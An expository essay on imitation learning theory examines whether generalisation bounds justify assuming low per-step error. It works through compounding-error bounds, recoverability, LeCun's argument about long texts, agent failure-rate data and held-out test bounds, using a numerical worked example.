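# Whether generalisation bounds justify assuming that a learned policy has low error across the data distribution

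## Stating the assumption exactly

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from recordings of another agent's behaviour. Engineers have used it for self-driving vehicles, robots and game-playing programs, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) includes text generation by language models among its applications. Mathematical analyses of such systems often assume that the learned behaviour has low error, meaning that on inputs like those it trained on, it departs from the recorded behaviour with only a small probability ε. Generalisation bounds, which are theorems from statistical learning theory that limit a predictor's error on unseen data, seem to be the natural support for this assumption. Whether they do support it depends on exactly what is being assumed, and the usual phrase, "low error across the data distribution", is ambiguous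 in several ways.

### Policies, episodes and a worked example

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state; otherwise it gives each action a probability. The expert is the policy that training tries to copy, and the learner is the policy that training produces. An episode is one run of T steps, and T is called the horizon. At each step the policy picks an action based on the current state and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state that depends on the action.

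Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to produce a learner. It uses ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action there as the correct answer. The most basic version looks for the policy that disagrees with the expert on the smallest fraction of recorded steps. In practice, engineers often minimise the log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, a learner that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 for that step, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

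In this worked example, engineers record an expert over 10,000 independent episodes of T = 100 steps, which gives one million state-action pairs. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode earns at most 100 points. The engineers train a network to copy the expert by behaviour cloning. The network has 1 million parameters, each stored in 8 bits. The engineers want 95% confidence that the learner's expected total reward per episode is at most 1 point below the expert's.

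The policy class Π is the set of policies that training could have returned. Here the parameters take up 8 million bits, so Π is finite, with at most 2 to the power 8,000,000 policies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) that storing real numbers at limited precision turns an infinite class into a finite one, to which the simplest bounds apply. The problem is realisable if Π contains the expert exactly, and the class is misspecified if it does not. We cannot tell which is true from the numbers above. If the expert reacts to something that the network never receives as input, the class is misspecified however many parameters the network has.

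### What "with probability 1 − δ" refers to

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example. A sample is a finite collection of draws from it, and the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. A predictor's training error is its average error on the examples it trained on. Its population error is its expected error on a new example from the distribution that produced them. Engineers can compute the training error but not the population error, because they don't know the distribution. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on either the gap or the population error.

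The gap can be very wide. *Understanding Machine Learning* illustrates this with a predictor of whether papayas are tasty that memorises its sample: it returns the recorded answer for fruit it has seen and "not tasty" for all other fruit. Its training error is zero, but half of the example's distribution is tasty and no fruit is likely to turn up twice, so its population error is one half, the same as a coin flip's. In imitation, the equivalent learner replays the expert's action in every recorded state and takes one fixed action everywhere else. The network in the worked example has 8 bits of parameters for each recorded step, so if there are no more than 256 actions, the parameter count alone does not rule out that it could store the expert's choice at every step.

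Any guarantee about the population error also has to allow for bad luck in the sample. Hajek and Raginsky (2019), in their lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain this with a coin of unknown bias. Toss it n times and use the share of heads as the estimate. Some sequences of tosses are good, in that the estimate lands within a chosen distance a of the true bias, and the rest are bad. Someone who does not know the bias has no way of telling which sort of sequence they are holding. What they can do is cap the probability of getting a bad one, which is at most 2·exp(−2na²) whatever the bias is. To keep that probability below δ it is enough to toss the coin

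n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2a²)

times. For a = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 18,445 tosses. Cutting δ to a tenth raises the number by about 62%, whereas cutting a to a tenth multiplies it by a hundred, so confidence is cheap and accuracy is expensive.

The probability 1 − δ is therefore over the draw of the sample. In the worked example δ is 0.05, so before anyone records the 10,000 episodes, there is at least a 95% chance that the bound will hold for them. After recording and training, the learner's population error is either under the cap or above it. It is easy to confuse δ, the chance that the guarantee fails, with ε, which is how often the learner may err when the guarantee holds.

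The assumption also requires defining what counts as one draw. Successive steps of an episode are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that formal work on imitation avoids this problem by studying repeated episodes, which are i.i.d. as wholes even though the steps inside them are not. This limits the theory to environments that restart. Their example is a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash, rather than one that has only a single car. The worked example is stipulated to restart, but it contains only 10,000 independent draws, one per episode, rather than a million.

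### The assumption as a formula

How often each state occurs depends on which policy chooses the actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines a policy's state distribution as the average, over the T steps, of the distribution of states at step t when that policy has chosen all the earlier actions. The expert and the learner therefore each have their own state distribution.

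Write πᴱ for the expert, πᴸ for the learner and sₜ for the state at step t of an episode that the expert runs. For a deterministic expert and learner, the assumption is then

(1/T) · Σₜ Pr[ πᴸ(sₜ) ≠ πᴱ(sₜ) ] ≤ ε, with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

The assumption is that the per-step error is at most ε. This error is the probability that, at a random step of an episode run by the expert, the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the same state. The expert controls the whole episode, and the learner's actions are never carried out.

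Papers define ε in slightly different ways. Foster and colleagues use the version above, which averages over the time steps. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, require the error to be at most ε at each time step. The difference matters when mistakes are concentrated in a few time steps. With T = 100, a learner that is perfect at 99 time steps and wrong 10% of the time at the remaining one has an ε of 0.001 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) defines ε as the probability of misguessing the expert's action "at each state". Taken literally, this only makes sense for a learner that randomises, because a deterministic learner facing a deterministic expert is either right or wrong in any given state. A bound at every state implies both of the other versions, but sampled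 data could hardly establish it, since many states will never appear in the sample.

The assumption also depends on what the learner is compared with. Syed and Schapire allow the expert to randomise, so they compare the learner's action with the one the expert happened to take. If the expert picks between two equally good actions by a fair coin flip in every state, a deterministic learner has an error of at least one half, even if every action it takes is as good as the expert's. Assuming a small ε in this form therefore also assumes that the expert is close to deterministic.

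### Where analyses rely on it

The clearest cases are reductions of imitation learning to classification. A reduction is a proof that a good solution to one problem yields a good solution to another. Here, if a classifier predicts the expert's actions with error ε, the policy that follows its predictions earns nearly as much reward as the expert, with a shortfall that depends on ε and T. Ross and colleagues state such a theorem for behaviour cloning, and its first line sets the learner's expected error on the expert's states equal to ε. This is legitimate because the theorem is a conditional. It holds whether or not anyone finds a policy with a small ε, and whoever wants to apply it has to show that ε is small.

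Syed and Schapire explain why they think the condition is reasonable before adopting it as "Assumption 1". They take the state and action at time step t from each recorded episode. Because the episodes are independent, these pairs are independent draws from a single distribution, and an ordinary classification algorithm can learn from them. They suppose that the class of classifiers is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"), which means that for any ε and δ, some algorithm gets within ε of the best error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples that grows polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. They obtain the assumption by training one classifier for each time step and dividing the permitted failure probability among the steps.

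That argument depends on two conditions. Some classifier in the class must predict the expert well, because the algorithm only approaches the best error available, and there must be enough episodes. Syed and Schapire state both conditions, but their theorem is general, so it gives no value of ε for a particular system until someone has checked the conditions for that system.

The premise is also stated without mathematics. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten human survival. One step of their case, as worded in the preprint, is that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well". This may well be true, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence for it without specifying ε, a horizon, and the situations in which the imitation has to be good. The natural reading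 is also more demanding than the formula. Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as "indistinguishability from humans", and their conclusion concerns what the system does when it is acting itself, whereas the formula covers single choices in situations that the expert brought about.

### Three inferences in one phrase

Predicting how a system will behave from a good training run can require up to three separate inferences. The first is from low error on the training sample to low error across the distribution, the second is from the states the expert visits to the states the learner visits, and the third is from low average error to the absence of any serious error. Generalisation bounds address only the first.

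In the worked example, that inference concerns the 10,001st episode. The learner agrees with the expert on nearly all of the recorded steps, and the engineers want to know whether it would agree as often on a new episode that the same expert runs under the same conditions. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, an introduction to this theory, stresses that PAC guarantees hold for every distribution, provided that error is measured on the distribution that supplied the training data. The theory doesn't require knowing what the distribution is, but it does require that the distribution not change.

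Once the learner runs the episodes itself, the distribution of states changes. The first state comes from the same source as before, but each later state depends on what the learner has already done. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) objected to treating imitation as standard supervised learning because the learned policy influences the inputs on which it is tested. A state that the expert never reaches has no weight in the per-step error, so the learner may do anything there without raising ε. This is harmless if the per-step error is exactly zero, because the learner then never leaves the expert's states. If the error is small but not zero, one disagreement with the expert can take the learner to a state the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case the expected loss grows in proportion to T²ε. Foster and colleagues use separate inequalities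 for the two steps in their derivation. The first, a generalisation bound, goes from the data to the per-step error. The second, which is not a generalisation bound, goes from the per-step error to lost reward.

A low average error does not rule out serious errors, even if the learner stays among the expert's states. A per-step error of 0.0001 means 100 disagreements, on average, in a million steps. These could be trivial slips scattered over all kinds of state, or they could all fall in one kind of state that makes up a ten-thousandth of the expert's experience and that the learner gets wrong every time. The value of ε is the same in both cases. Skalse notes that PAC learning requires the learned function only to have low error, not to be the true one. Relatedly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a reward that departs from what its designers want "even only rarely"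 can lead to very bad states, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

The tolerance in the worked example is an average. Suppose the expert earns the full 100 points in every episode. A learner that matches it in 99 episodes out of 100 and earns nothing in the remaining one loses 1 point per episode on average, which meets the engineers' requirement.

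## Working out how small the error must be

The learner that matches the expert in 99 episodes and earns nothing in the hundredth need only take one wrong action at the start of the bad episode, if that action leads somewhere from which it never earns another point. That is one disagreement in 10,000 of the expert's steps, a per-step error of 0.0001, and it lowers the learner's average by 1 point per episode, the most the engineers will tolerate. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in episodes of T steps that each earn between 0 and 1 point, a learner with per-step error ε earns on average at most T²ε less per episode than the expert, so no learner with a per-step error of 0.0001 can do worse than this one.

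### From one mistake to lost reward

In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) proves this by splitting the episodes at each step into those where the learner has already made a mistake and those where it has not. The same idea gives a short derivation when both the expert and the learner are deterministic.

Write εₜ for the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at step t of an episode that the expert runs. The per-step error ε is the average of these T numbers, so they add up to Tε. Now imagine the expert and the learner running side by side from the same starting state and with the same luck, so that the environment responds identically for as long as they act identically. Their two episodes are the same up to the first disagreement. Let qₜ be the probability that they have disagreed by the end of step t. The probability that at least one of several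 events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so

qₜ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ.

The right-hand side includes only errors on the expert's states. This is valid because the learned policy always first disagrees with the expert in a state that the expert would also have reached.

In the episodes without a disagreement so far, the learner earns exactly what the expert earns at step t. In the others it loses at most 1 point at that step, whatever it does. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most qₜ, and adding up the steps gives

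total loss ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T ≤ T·ε₁ + (T − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_T ≤ T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

Each εₜ is multiplied by the number of steps still to play, since a first mistake at step 1 can spoil all 100 steps of an episode, but one at step 100 can spoil only that step. If the error is the same at every time step, the middle expression comes to T(T + 1)ε/2, which for T = 100 is 5,050ε instead of 10,000ε. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, get T(T − 1)ε/2 because they count only the steps after the mistake. Bounding the error at each time step, rather than the average error, therefore roughly halves the bound here.

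The derivation does not require mistakes to be independent. It also assumes nothing about how the learner behaves after its first mistake, since it counts the maximum loss for every later step. One factor of T is the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other is the number of points that mistake can lose. Foster and colleagues separate the two by writing R for the maximum total reward in an episode, which makes the loss at most of order R·T·ε. If an episode gives a single point at the end, R is 1 and the loss is at most Tε points. But as a share of the maximum reward, the loss is at most Tε whether reward comes at every step or only at the end, so changing when reward is given does not make a tolerance of 1% easier to meet.

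The first of those factors can also be improved. The whole-episode disagreement ρ equals q_T, and Tε is only an upper bound on it. Foster and colleagues avoid the square by bounding ρ directly from the data.

The analysis so far counts how often the learner and the expert disagree, which suits a choice among a few distinct actions. If the action is a steering angle, the learner will almost never match the expert's number exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound allows any loss. Analyses of such tasks have to measure how far apart the two actions are, and the theory is harder. *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2025) describes compounding errors as more benign in discrete settings, where the growth is at most quadratic.

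### An example that loses the full amount

Ross and Bagnell's own example, whose numbers Sokolov works through, reaches their bound with only three states. Every episode starts in state 0. The expert takes an action there that leads to state 1, then stays in state 1 for the other T − 1 steps. The wrong action in state 0 leads to state 2, which the expert never visits. The learner copies the expert perfectly in state 1. In state 0 it takes the wrong action with probability Tε (so ε can be at most 1/T), and in state 2 it always takes the wrong action and never leaves.

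The expert spends one step in every T in state 0, so the learner's per-step error is Tε × 1/T = ε. Its mistakes in state 2 add nothing to this. When the learner runs the episode itself, it loses all T points with probability Tε, so its expected loss is T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, it takes the wrong turn in 1% of episodes and loses 100 points each time. Behaviour cloning could easily produce this learner, since the recordings don't show the right action in state 2.

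Kääriäinen's example, which Ross and colleagues cite and Sokolov derives, spreads the measured error evenly across the steps instead of putting it all on the first. A program labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, using the previous label as an input, and all the correct labels in this sequence are the same. Given a correct previous label, the program gets the next one wrong with probability ε. When it works alone, its input is its own previous label, which it usually repeats, so after one mistake it stays wrong until a second mistake flips it back. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the expected number of wrong labels is about 29, compared with 1 if the previous label were always correct. For much smaller values of ε, the expected number is close to T(T + 1)ε/2, the same expression as in the derivation.

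These cases are constructed, but the same mechanism occurs in practice. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from screen images and a person's steering. Its error on recordings kept out of training was close to its training error, so it had not just memorised its examples. It still went off the road about three or four times per lap, and more training data did not fix this. Small steering errors took the car towards the edge of the road, where the images looked unlike nearly everything in the recordings and the program steered worse. Even a valid generalisation bound would not have justified expecting this program to drive well.

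### When the expert could recover

The quadratic bound treats every mistake as if it ruined the rest of the episode. In many tasks a competent policy could put a mistake right within a few steps. Recoverability, written μ, measures this: it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Formally, let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onwards when action a is taken in state s and the expert chooses every later action. Then

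μ = the largest value, over all t, s and a, of Qₜ(s, expert's action) − Qₜ(s, a).

Duisterhof and colleagues compare two walkers who misstep equally often. One is crossing a flat field, where a bad step does almost no harm, and the other is on a narrow mountain ridge. The walkers have very different values of μ despite having the same error rate.

Ross and colleagues prove the corresponding bound with a series of hybrid policies. In hybrid t, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid T is the learner. Going from hybrid t − 1 to hybrid t changes only who acts at step t. If the two would choose the same action there, nothing changes, and if they would not, the switch costs at most μ, because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the T switches gives

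total loss ≤ μTε′,

where ε′ is the average probability of a disagreement at each step. With μ = 1 and T = 100, a loss of at most 1 point requires ε′ to be no more than 0.01, which is a hundred times the error that the quadratic bound permits.

The error ε′ is the learner's error on its own states, because in each hybrid the learner has chosen all the earlier actions. A test on the expert's recordings does not measure it. The three-state example shows how much ε′ can differ from the error on the expert's states. Suppose that every correct action earns 1 point, that every wrong one earns nothing, and that the expert's action in state 2 leads straight back to state 1. A wrong turn then loses only 1 point if the expert takes over, so μ = 1. But the learner loses 100 points whenever it takes the wrong turn, because the expert does not take over and the learner never picks the action that leads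 back. The learner's error is 0.0001 on the expert's states, but on its own states it is wrong at every step of 1% of its episodes, so ε′ is 0.01. This makes μTε′ equal to 1 point, the same as T²ε.

A forgiving environment therefore helps only a learner that can recover from its mistakes. Getting the linear bound in practice requires training the learner on situations that its own actions have produced, with the expert supplying the right action for each. Even then μ can be large. On the mountain ridge it may be as large as T, which would make the bound T²ε′, again quadratic in T.

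### Experts that randomise and tasks without a fixed end

The expert in the derivation above is deterministic. Syed and Schapire allow the expert to randomise, and their bound is much weaker. If the learner's error is at most ε at every time step and each state earns at most 1 point, the loss is at most 2√ε·T².

The square root arises because we don't know how the disagreements are spread across states. Suppose a deterministic learner disagrees with the expert's actual choice 1% of the time. The expert might take the learner's action 99% of the time in every state, or always in most states and never in a few. Syed and Schapire handle both possibilities by picking a threshold ε₁ and calling a state good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − ε₁. At most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's states at any time step are then bad. The bound therefore has two terms,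 ε₁T² for the small disagreements in good states and (ε/ε₁)T² for the bad states. Their sum is smallest when ε₁ = √ε, which gives the theorem. For a deterministic expert the split is unnecessary, and one of their lemmas gives T²ε directly.

Their second theorem, which applies to good experts, limits the loss to 4εT³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy. Halving ε halves the first term, whereas the first theorem, which uses the square root of ε, requires a quarter of the error to halve its bound. However, the second theorem has a third factor of T. For an optimal expert, both theorems become vacuous when the error exceeds 1/(4T²), because they then allow a loss of more than T points, and no learner can lose more than T. At T = 100 this limit is 0.000025, a quarter of the error at which the quadratic bound gives the engineers what they want. Neither theorem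 helps with the coin-flipping expert, since an error of one half is far above this limit.

Theorists usually handle tasks with no fixed end by discounting, which means multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. The total reward is then at most 1/(1 − γ), which replaces T and equals 100 when γ = 0.99. The lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* give a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 20,000ε at γ = 0.99. They also adapt the three-state example, where the loss is now γε/(1 − γ)², or 9,900ε. The square is therefore unavoidable here too, and the bound is at most about twice as large as it needs to be.

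Bagnell recommends reading T more generally as an effective horizon, meaning how long a mistake can keep having effects. If a learner driving a car is reliably back in its lane within 50 steps of any mistake, then a drive of 10,000 steps is more like a series of short episodes than one long one. The learner loses at most about 50 points per mistake, and a tolerance of 1% requires an error of about 0.0002 however long the drive is. This looser requirement depends entirely on the learner reliably recovering from its mistakes, which needs separate evidence.

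### The required error in numbers

A loss of 1% of the maximum reward is 0.01T points. Setting each bound equal to this and solving for the error gives 0.01/T for the quadratic bound, 0.01/μ for the linear bound, and 0.000025/T² for Syed and Schapire's first theorem.

| Horizon T | Quadratic bound, T²ε | Linear bound, μ = 1 | Linear bound, μ = 10 | Syed and Schapire, any expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
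| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The linear columns refer to errors on the learner's own states, and the others to errors on the expert's states.

In the quadratic column, the expected number of disagreements per episode is always 0.01. As the task gets longer, the same share of episodes may contain a mistake, even though each episode has more steps at which one could happen. The linear bound with μ = 1 allows one disagreement in every hundred steps, or 100 in an episode of 10,000 steps. At that horizon the two requirements differ by a factor of 10,000, so whether an error rate is low enough depends on whether mistakes are recoverable.

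The engineers in the worked example cannot confirm an error as small as the last column requires. An error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ would produce one disagreement in 400 data sets of a million steps each, so they could not use their recordings to distinguish it from an error several hundred times as large. Their target is 0.0001 if their expert is deterministic, but they will need a different analysis if it randomises.

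### LeCun's argument about long texts

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar calculation famous in talks in 2023. Language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then a text of n tokens is correct with probability

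(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e = 0.01, a text of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that models of this kind cannot be made reliable without a major redesign.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability e at every token, and that a text that has gone wrong stays wrong. The second assumption is also why the loss is so high in the three-state example. Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't assume independence. It uses only the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is at most ne, and an upper bound can't show that a long text will fail. LeCun's formula is an equality, so it does need independence.

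If errors aren't independent, the exponential decline can disappear. Suppose a model gets every token wrong in 1% of its texts and no token wrong in the rest. Its average error per token is 0.01, as before, but 99% of its texts are correct at any length. Real errors presumably fall between these two cases. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost impossible to get wrong, while a few determine whether a proof or a program will work. If only one token in twenty is decisive, the relevant exponent is n/20.

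Recovery changes the formula more fundamentally. If Kääriäinen's labelling program has probability r of getting back on track at each step, instead of ε, the probability of being off track levels off at e/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, it stays just under 1% however long the text gets, whereas LeCun's formula gives a text of 10,000 tokens about one chance in 22,000 of being correct. This reply works when only the end result counts, as in a calculation where a wrong line is later corrected, but not when an agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

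One can accept the formula and still reject LeCun's conclusion, because he holds e constant as n grows, and e is not fixed. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

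The per-step error ε differs from e because it counts any disagreement with the expert, even one that isn't a mistake. If a model writes "large" where the recorded author wrote "big", that adds to ε but not to e. For text, ε can therefore be high while e is low, so a measured ε can't simply be substituted for e in LeCun's formula.

### Is the error rate constant?

Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bear on whether e stays the same throughout a long task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and tracks how the agents' success rate falls as the human time increases. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time explains the results on METR's research-engineering tasks well. Under this model,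 every agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent's half-life is one hour, someone who can tolerate only a 1% chance of failure could use it only for tasks of up to about 52 seconds.

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the task. He left open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks. The fit doesn't show that an agent's error rate stays constant while it works, because the long tasks in such a data set are different tasks from the short ones, and differences between tasks can imitate or hide a change in the error rate. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a failure risk of 0.1% per minute and the other half 5% per minute. The risk is constant within each task, but across all the tasks the failure rate appears to fall from about 2.6% per minute at the start to about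 0.13% after 100 minutes, because by then the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. Similarly, a rate that rises within each task could look constant when tasks with different risks are pooled.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to lengthen a task without changing its difficulty and check each step. Sinha and colleagues come close to this by giving the language model the plan and knowledge it needs, so that a longer task requires more execution but no new ideas. They found that models are more likely to make a mistake when their context, the text they are working from, contains their own earlier mistakes, and that the length of the context alone did not explain this. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before each answer reduced it.

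This counts against the premise of independent errors, but it does not refute LeCun's conclusion about long texts. The probability of completing a task without error depends only on the error rate before the first mistake, and the effect Sinha and colleagues found begins after it. The effect does weaken the reply that models can recover from errors, because a model that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another just when it needs to recover. Bagnell's car likewise became more likely to err when it neared the edge of the road. The results date from September 2025, and thinking reduces the effect, so its size needs to be measured again in any later system. The cleanest test would give a model the same step at the same position in the task, once with a correct history and once with errors planted in it.

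The quadratic bound already assumes the worst about everything after the first mistake, so an error rate measured on the expert's correct histories is the right input for it. The linear bound requires the error rate when the history includes the learner's own mistakes. If that rate is higher, using the rate from the expert's histories in μTε′ will make the expected loss look smaller than it is.

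## Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations

Under the quadratic bound, the engineers need a per-step error of at most 0.0001 on the expert's states. The most direct way to check this is to set some recordings aside, train without them, and count how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's on those recordings. The count alone does not guarantee that the error is low enough, because a policy with an error of 0.001, ten times too high, still has better than one chance in three of agreeing with the expert on all of 1,000 fresh states.

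### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose that training is over, so the learner is one fixed policy, and that the engineers score it on m independent draws from the expert's state distribution. Each draw is then like a toss of a coin that comes up "disagree" with probability ε. The number of disagreements K follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[K ≤ k] = Σᵢ (m choose i) · εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

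Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, turns this into an upper limit on ε. If k disagreements are observed, the limit is the largest value of ε for which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ. The limit is too low only if, under the true ε, that probability is below δ. Whatever the true ε is, the chance of observing such a small k is at most δ.

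If the learner makes no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε ≤ ln(1/δ)/m,

or about 3/m at 95% confidence, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3. To certify an error of 0.0001, the engineers need 29,956 independent states and no disagreements.

The better-known Hoeffding bound comes from capping the binomial sum instead of computing it. For any λ > 0, K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

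Pr[K ≤ k] ≤ e^(λk) · (1 − ε + εe^(−λ))ᵐ.

When k/m is below ε, the best choice of λ reduces the right-hand side to exp(−m·KL), where, with q = k/m,

KL = q·ln(q/ε) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

This is the Chernoff bound. KL is always at least 2(ε − q)², and substituting that and solving for ε gives Hoeffding's version:

ε ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Hoeffding's formula is a poor choice here, although it is easy to use and holds for any loss between 0 and 1. With no errors in 30,000 states, it gives an upper limit of 0.0071 on the error rate, about seventy times the exact limit. Lowering it to 0.0001 would take 150 million error-free states. The formula is this loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, which is that of a fair coin. The variance is much smaller when errors are rare, and the exact calculation takes this into account.

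Langford also warns against the shortcut of reporting the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations estimated from the test itself. If the learner makes no errors, the estimated standard deviation and the error bar are both zero, however few states the test contained.

### How many independent states the recordings contain

Only whole episodes are independent, so the million recorded steps are not a million independent draws. A safe procedure is to score the learner at just one randomly chosen time step in each held-out episode. The probability of a disagreement at such a step is by definition the per-step error, so the binomial calculation applies exactly.

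The 10,000 episodes therefore supply 10,000 draws. If the learner agreed with the expert on all of them, the engineers could conclude that ε is at most 0.0003, which allows a loss of 3 points per episode instead of 1. That is the best case, and it leaves no recordings for training. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice people hold out 10 to 35% of their data. With 20% held out, the limit on ε rises to 0.0015 and the permitted loss to 15 points.

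A test on 300 episodes of 100 steps each should be treated as 300 independent samples, rather than 30,000, because errors can cluster within episodes. If the learner never disagrees with the expert in those episodes, the test supports an error limit of 0.01, the same as 300 independently sampled steps would. Suppose that in one episode out of every thousand the learner misclassifies the situation at the start and disagrees with the expert at every step, and that in the rest it never disagrees. Its per-step error is 0.001. There is a 74% chance that 300 episodes include none of the bad ones, so engineers who treated all 30,000 steps as independent would probably certify an error limit of 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate.

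Scoring every step does no harm as long as the engineers count episodes rather than steps. It also lets them bound the whole-episode disagreement ρ.

### Good policies that fail

A policy that meets the target can still be likely to fail the test, because the calculation only limits the chance of certifying a bad policy. A policy with a true error of 0.00009, just under the target, gets through 29,956 states without an error only 7% of the time. At half the target error, a policy still fails about three times out of four. To pass with 95% probability, it would need an error of about 0.0000017, nearly sixty times lower than the target.

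A single disagreement in 30,000 states raises the upper limit to 0.00016. Langford's lower limit, calculated by the same method, is about 0.000002, so the policy's true error rate could be far below the 0.0001 target or above it. A larger test, with its size fixed beforehand, can tolerate some errors and still certify the target. The table gives approximate test sizes for doing so at 95% confidence, and the probability that policies with different true error rates pass.

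| Errors allowed | Independent states needed | Passes if ε = 0.00009 | Passes if ε = 0.00005 | Passes if ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 7% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 7% | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 9% | 57% | over 99% |
| 17 | 255,000 | 12% | 90% | over 99% |

If each episode contributes one state, the test in the last row requires 255,000 held-out episodes, about 25 times as many as the engineers recorded in total. Even then, the test is reliable only for a policy whose error is at most half the allowed maximum.

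### Why the network does not matter

The derivation doesn't use the number of parameters, the training algorithm or the policy class. After training, the learned policy is a fixed rule that either agrees with the expert in a given state or doesn't, and the held-out states played no part in choosing it. Langford describes the procedure as a game in which the learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples. He notes that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution in question. The problem doesn't have to be realisable either. If the policy class is misspecified, the test finds more disagreements.

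A bound computed from the training data is looser because the data influenced which policy came out, so the bound typically has to hold at once for every policy that training might have returned. The test bound has to hold only for the policy being tested. For a simple count of errors, it can hardly be tightened, because the exact limit fails in almost exactly a fraction δ of tests if the true error is large enough, as Langford points out.

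In experiments, test bounds have mostly been lower than PAC-Bayes bounds, which are among the tightest that use training data. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution, and it grows with that distribution's distance from one fixed in advance. Picard-Weibel and colleagues collected experiments in which researchers had trained a first predictor on part of the data, then used the rest both to refine it and to compute a PAC-Bayes bound. They compared each bound with the test bound the researchers would have got by skipping the refinement and using the rest as a test set. The test bound was lower in 13 of 14 cases. For one network that reads handwritten digits, it was 1.20%, compared with 1.55% for PAC-Bayes. In the one exception, the test bound was 22.9% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call PAC-Bayes, as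 used in these experiments, "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

The case for training bounds is strongest when the data set is very small, because holding anything out damages the learner. Langford found that a simple training bound was sometimes tighter than a test bound on his smaller data sets. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) looked for such cases in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*. They used 30 to 60 examples from artificial tasks simple enough that they could optimise every part of the bound numerically. The PAC-Bayes bound was about as tight as the Chernoff test bound but looser than the exact binomial one.

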